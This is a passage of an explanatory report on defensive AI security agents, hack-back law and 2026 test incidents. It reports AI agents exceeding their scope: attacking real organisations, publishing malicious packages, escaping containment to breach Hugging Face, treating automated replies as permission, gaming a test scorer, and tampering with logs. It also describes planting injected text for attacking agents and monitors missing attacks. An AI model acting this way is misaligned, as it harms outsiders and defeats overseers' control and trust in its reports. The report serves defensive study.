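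A defender could cite the Perplexity ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit said that sending instructions to someone else's agent didn't, by itself, mean Perplexity had gained entry to Amazon's servers. The hospital could say that it too had only supplied text, and that the attacker's own tool acted on it. This argument might help with text that wastes an agent's time or asks for its address. It is weak once the provider controls the machine, because the court left open whether control over an agent could amount to entry. The cases also differ because Perplexity's customers wanted the assistant to follow Perplexity's instructions, while the attacker doesn't want his agent to follow the hospital's.

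The attacker's agent may also be running on the small firm's server. In that case, Mantis's more aggressive version would give the provider control of an innocent party's computer. Honest agents, such as a patient's AI assistant looking for an appointment, could also read the text. The hospital should put the text only on decoys that no legitimate visitor has a reason to open, and word it so that it does no harm if the wrong agent follows it.

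Attackers can exploit the same weakness in the hospital's agent. A file name or log entry could contain an instruction to shut down the firm's server "on the hospital's orders." The instruction gives the agent no authority, because its author can't speak for the hospital or the firm. The provider should therefore store the agent's permissions where nothing in the files the agent reads can change them.

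### Developers' usage policies

A provider that builds its agent on another company's model has also agreed to that company's usage policy. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, prohibits using its models to compromise computers and networks, but Anthropic said it would continue to support work such as finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, prohibits "malicious or abusive cyber activity." Neither policy has an exception for victims who hack back.

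The hospital has little room to argue under Anthropic's rule, since the firm hasn't consented. Under OpenAI's wording, a victim might claim that a search for stolen records is neither malicious nor abusive, but OpenAI decides how to apply its policy and could reject that interpretation.

These policies are contracts, so breaking one isn't a crime in itself. But a developer that detected a break-in could suspend the provider's account, and the hospital might lose its automated defenses in the middle of an attack. The developer can decide what its model may do, but like the hospital, it has no authority over the firm's server, so the provider would still need the firm's permission to enter it.

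A provider can avoid a developer's supervision by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Happe and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that small open-weight models can compete with larger ones at breaking into systems. Usage policies will therefore stop some careless companies, but a determined one can get around them.

### Whose permission the hospital's agent needs

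The records are again flowing to the small firm's server in Germany, and the agent has to choose what to do.

| Action | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|
| Block the connection and save the logs | The hospital's |
| Set up decoys and text that wastes an attacking agent's time | The hospital's |
| Search the billing company's systems for the thief | The billing company's, in writing |
| Ask the hosting company to suspend the firm's server | Nobody's to ask; the host decides under its own terms |
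| Inspect the firm's server or delete the records from it | The firm's, in writing |
| Redirect a domain the thief uses | A court's, for the registrar or registry to carry out |
| Plant beacons that report from outside | The hospital's to plant them; disputed once they run on another machine |
| Enter or disable the firm's server without its consent | Federal officials' written approval, for a Participating Company only; Germany's too under German law |
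| Take control of the attacking agent's machine | The machine's owner; otherwise the same approvals as for the firm's server |

The agent can take the first two actions within seconds, because the hospital can give permission in advance. The provider should also get the billing company's agreement beforehand, because its staff might not answer the phone at night. The provider can't get the firm's agreement in advance, because it had never heard of the firm before the attack. But as soon as the agent has the server's address, it can draft a message to the firm and its hosting company and ask a person at the provider to send it.

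## Do AI agents stay within the limits they are given?

AI agents don't reliably stay within their limits. In security tests during 2026, several broke into outsiders' systems without being told to. The developers' safeguards were off and some of the tasks had setup errors, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's security agent would exceed its limits. But they are a good reason for a provider to restrict an agent with barriers as well as instructions.

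### The case for an agent that acts alone

Attackers now automate much of an intrusion. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using a tool called ARTEX against organizations around the world since at least August. Brett Leatherman, head of the bureau's cyber division, said some attackers had gone from targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in under three hours, Infosecurity Magazine reports. At that speed, a hospital whose security staff have gone home could lose control of its network before anyone reads the first alert.

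On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives its fastest time as 5 hours and 18 minutes.

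A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. No human or AI security team was responding to them, so the test does not show how they would perform against a hospital whose own agent was monitoring its network.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need agents with offensive skill. Until recently, they write, a shortage of skilled people protected most organizations, because tailored attacks took expert work and attackers saved them for a few valuable victims. AI agents can try thousands of targets cheaply and profit even if most attempts fail. Safeguards in commercial models don't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines, and AISI has found that recent open-weight models match the hacking skill of leading closed models released four to seven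 months earlier. Defenders therefore need to find out how an attack would work before someone carries it out.

This argument for having offensive skill doesn't require anyone to use that skill on outsiders. Zhuo and colleagues would confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks, and use what those agents learn to build defense-only agents. The UK Government has given its teams frontier models to examine the code those teams publish. A hospital could likewise let an agent attack a copy of its network, then fix the weaknesses the agent found.

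It may be hard to build an agent that can only defend. Zhuo and colleagues also argue that removing examples of attacks from a model's training data doesn't remove its ability to attack, because much of that ability comes from general reasoning about how systems work. If they are right, an agent trained for defense could probably still work out how to enter the small firm's server, so the provider couldn't rely on a lack of skill to keep it out.

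The need for speed doesn't justify hack-back either. After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, detect intruders quickly and be able to isolate compromised systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An agent can do all of this on its client's own network, and faster than it could break into an unfamiliar server, because it already has access.

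### AISI's agents on the open internet

In July 2026 AISI found that some agents in its tests had acted against real people and organizations. The tests gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent).

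In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to support its request. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it said that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on people being careful.

AISI's own choices contributed. It left the agents' internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone because it thought models with safety training wouldn't need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible unless the agent exceeded its scope. That error can't be the whole explanation, because some agents exceeded their scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

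### When the instructions are clearer

AISI later tested whether newer models would behave the same way, this time in a simulation that touched no live systems. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. With its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

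AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside the list. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main weakness of the test is that a model may notice it is in a simulation. It might then attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it seems to be under test. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, the opposite of AISI's ranking. Both results could be correct, since the tests set different tasks, but a provider can't assume that the rate from either one applies to a hospital. OpenAI's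 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from the previous January. In all four, the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

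Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the fictional target of an exercise. In its reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of what the model was authorized to do would probably have helped.

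Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. In reruns, stronger hints that the systems were real changed its behavior little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognizing that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

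Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup. After a longer investigation, it now attributes them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's models may therefore be improving, though AISI's results showed the opposite trend for OpenAI's models.

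### Would a defensive agent behave the same way?

These agents had orders to break into a system, unlike a hospital's agent, which would be told to protect one. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as serious as these four. Safeguards on released products should also help. Anthropic says the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth.

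However, a defender may not have those safeguards. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, suffered a break-in in July and tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and advises other defenders to have one ready. That advice is sensible for studying logs, but a provider that builds an active agent on such a model has to supply its own filters, and the test results with classifiers off are more relevant to that agent.

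An agent's goal also affects whether it stays within its limits. If the hospital tells its agent to recover the stolen records, the agent may find no way to do so on the hospital's own network, much like the AISI agents whose task looked impossible. If the goal is instead to stop records from leaving, the agent can succeed by blocking a connection. Providers should set goals that an agent can reach without leaving its scope.

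Even a low failure rate can lead to frequent intrusions when agents handle many incidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider's agents handle 200 incidents a day and enter an outsider's system in one out of every 1,000. The provider would break into somebody's computer every five days on average. No one appears to have published a measurement of the real rate for defensive agents at work.

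### What Hugging Face knew, and when

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of hack-back because investigators later identified the attackers, which were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in what it thought was an isolated environment. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them with the test.

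The table follows OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in July 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Agents reach the internet and find leaked Hugging Face credentials | No sign that anyone knows |
| 11–13 | Nobody has connected the agents with Hugging Face | Intruders spread through internal systems over a weekend |
| 16 | The company hasn't yet linked its tests to the attack | It announces an attack by an autonomous agent system |
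| 17 | It asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | It is still assessing the damage |
| 20 | It finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files | It confirms that it has already replaced two of them |

On July 16, five days before OpenAI announced its role, Hugging Face knew a lot about what the intruders had done but very little about who they were. It wrote that it didn't know whether the model was a commercial one that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an unrestricted open-weight one. The model that did most of the damage was neither. It was a research model running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards.

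Hugging Face responded entirely on its own systems. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. AI agents helped it analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. The intruders had taken less than 13 hours to go from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

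A counterattack would probably have come too late to stop them. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's later timeline, which ends with an action on the afternoon of Monday, July 13. Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week," so it had a few hours at most before that action. By July 16 it had improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

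### Whose machines would a counterattack have hit?

The agents worked through other people's computers and accounts. One of their main bases was a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on its service. The agents took over the customer's part of the service and launched much of the attack from there. They also stored tools and stolen credentials in the account of a user of another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. They passed results through public websites and sent some commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself.

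If Hugging Face had attacked the nearest machine, it would have hit another victim, the Modal customer. That might not have stopped the attack, since Hugging Face described a swarm of short-lived environments with a command system that moved itself from place to place. If Hugging Face had managed to trace the attack to its source and disable the machines there, it would have damaged the research systems of one of its own customers. It might also have destroyed evidence that OpenAI later used to connect the two investigations.

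By July 20, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. This was a valuable lead, but a server's name doesn't show whether its owner is the attacker or a victim. OpenAI was arguably both, because its agents had also broken into its own research systems. Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI could stop the tests, remove the agents' accounts and close their route to the internet, with far less risk to others than if an outsider had intervened.

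Retaliation wouldn't have deterred the agents. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 agents were on the board, trying to trick the software that scored their test. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so nobody was weighing the risk of retaliation. The prospect of lawsuits could still make a company contain its agents better, without the victim having to hack anyone.

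Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the same attack would have become an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. On July 16, Hugging Face couldn't publicly rule out that a Chinese company's model was responsible. A victim that blamed China and struck a Chinese server would have attacked a country that had nothing to do with the intrusion.

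The strongest argument for entering a machine in this case is that someone who looked inside the Modal customer's program might have found the source sooner. But the customer or Modal could have provided the same records, and neither had an obvious reason to protect the intruders.

### Ways to limit a defensive agent

A provider can combine several limits on an agent. The cost in speed falls mostly on steps outside the client's network.

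| Limit | Cost in speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of client systems | None for listed machines; a delay for others | The list can be out of date, and an agent may find a way around it |
| Human approval for any step outside | Minutes by day, perhaps hours at night | The person may not understand the request |
| Logs | Almost none | They explain a mistake only after it has happened |
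| Evidence to hosts or police | Minutes to days | Someone else decides whether to act |

An allowlist names the machines that an agent may touch. GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond such a list when the list appeared only in its instructions, so the provider's network equipment should enforce the list too. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that good containment shouldn't depend on a model respecting its boundaries. It now plans to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

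The attack on Hugging Face is another reason to base the list on ownership. The intruders connected the Modal customer's environment to Hugging Face's private network. A defensive agent with permission to act on everything in that network could have treated the customer's machine as Hugging Face's own and wiped it.

Network barriers can fail as well. OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet, but they reached it through a service that supplied them with software packages. A hospital's agent will also need some outside services, such as a source of security updates. The provider should limit the number of these services and add a separate barrier that would still contain the agent if one of them let it through. These restrictions needn't slow the agent down on the hospital's own machines.

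Human approval works only if a human gives it, so the software should treat an automated reply, or no reply, as a refusal. The person also needs to understand what the agent is doing. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff correctly traced the activity to a hacking test but missed its significance and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this was one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. AISI's staff did better in July, when they ended every run within an hour of an alert.

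Waiting for approval does the hospital little harm in most attacks, because its agent can already cut the connection within seconds. Few steps outside the network are as urgent. The main exception is a flood of traffic that the hospital can't filter, because every minute of waiting could affect patients. The provider can agree beforehand with the hospital's internet company on what the agent may request without a person's approval. The internet company would then filter the flood on its own equipment.

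The agent mustn't be able to change its own logs, so the provider should send them to a system the agent can't reach. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined were fake.

A monitor that reads logs as they arrive can also block an action before it does harm. OpenAI concluded that safeguards need to work as fast as the agents. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the kinds of behavior in its incidents. But another of its monitors, which reviews an agent's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. For a defensive agent, the safer test is whether the machine it is about to access is on the list of permitted machines, regardless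 of the agent's explanation of why it may enter an outsider's server.

Handing over evidence is the slowest option when the recipient doesn't know the sender or doesn't recognize the problem. It can also be fast. A hosting provider acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft about TrickBot. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16, but the two companies themselves established the link to OpenAI four days later. They did so by comparing stolen credentials, a server name and an account name, without entering each other's systems.
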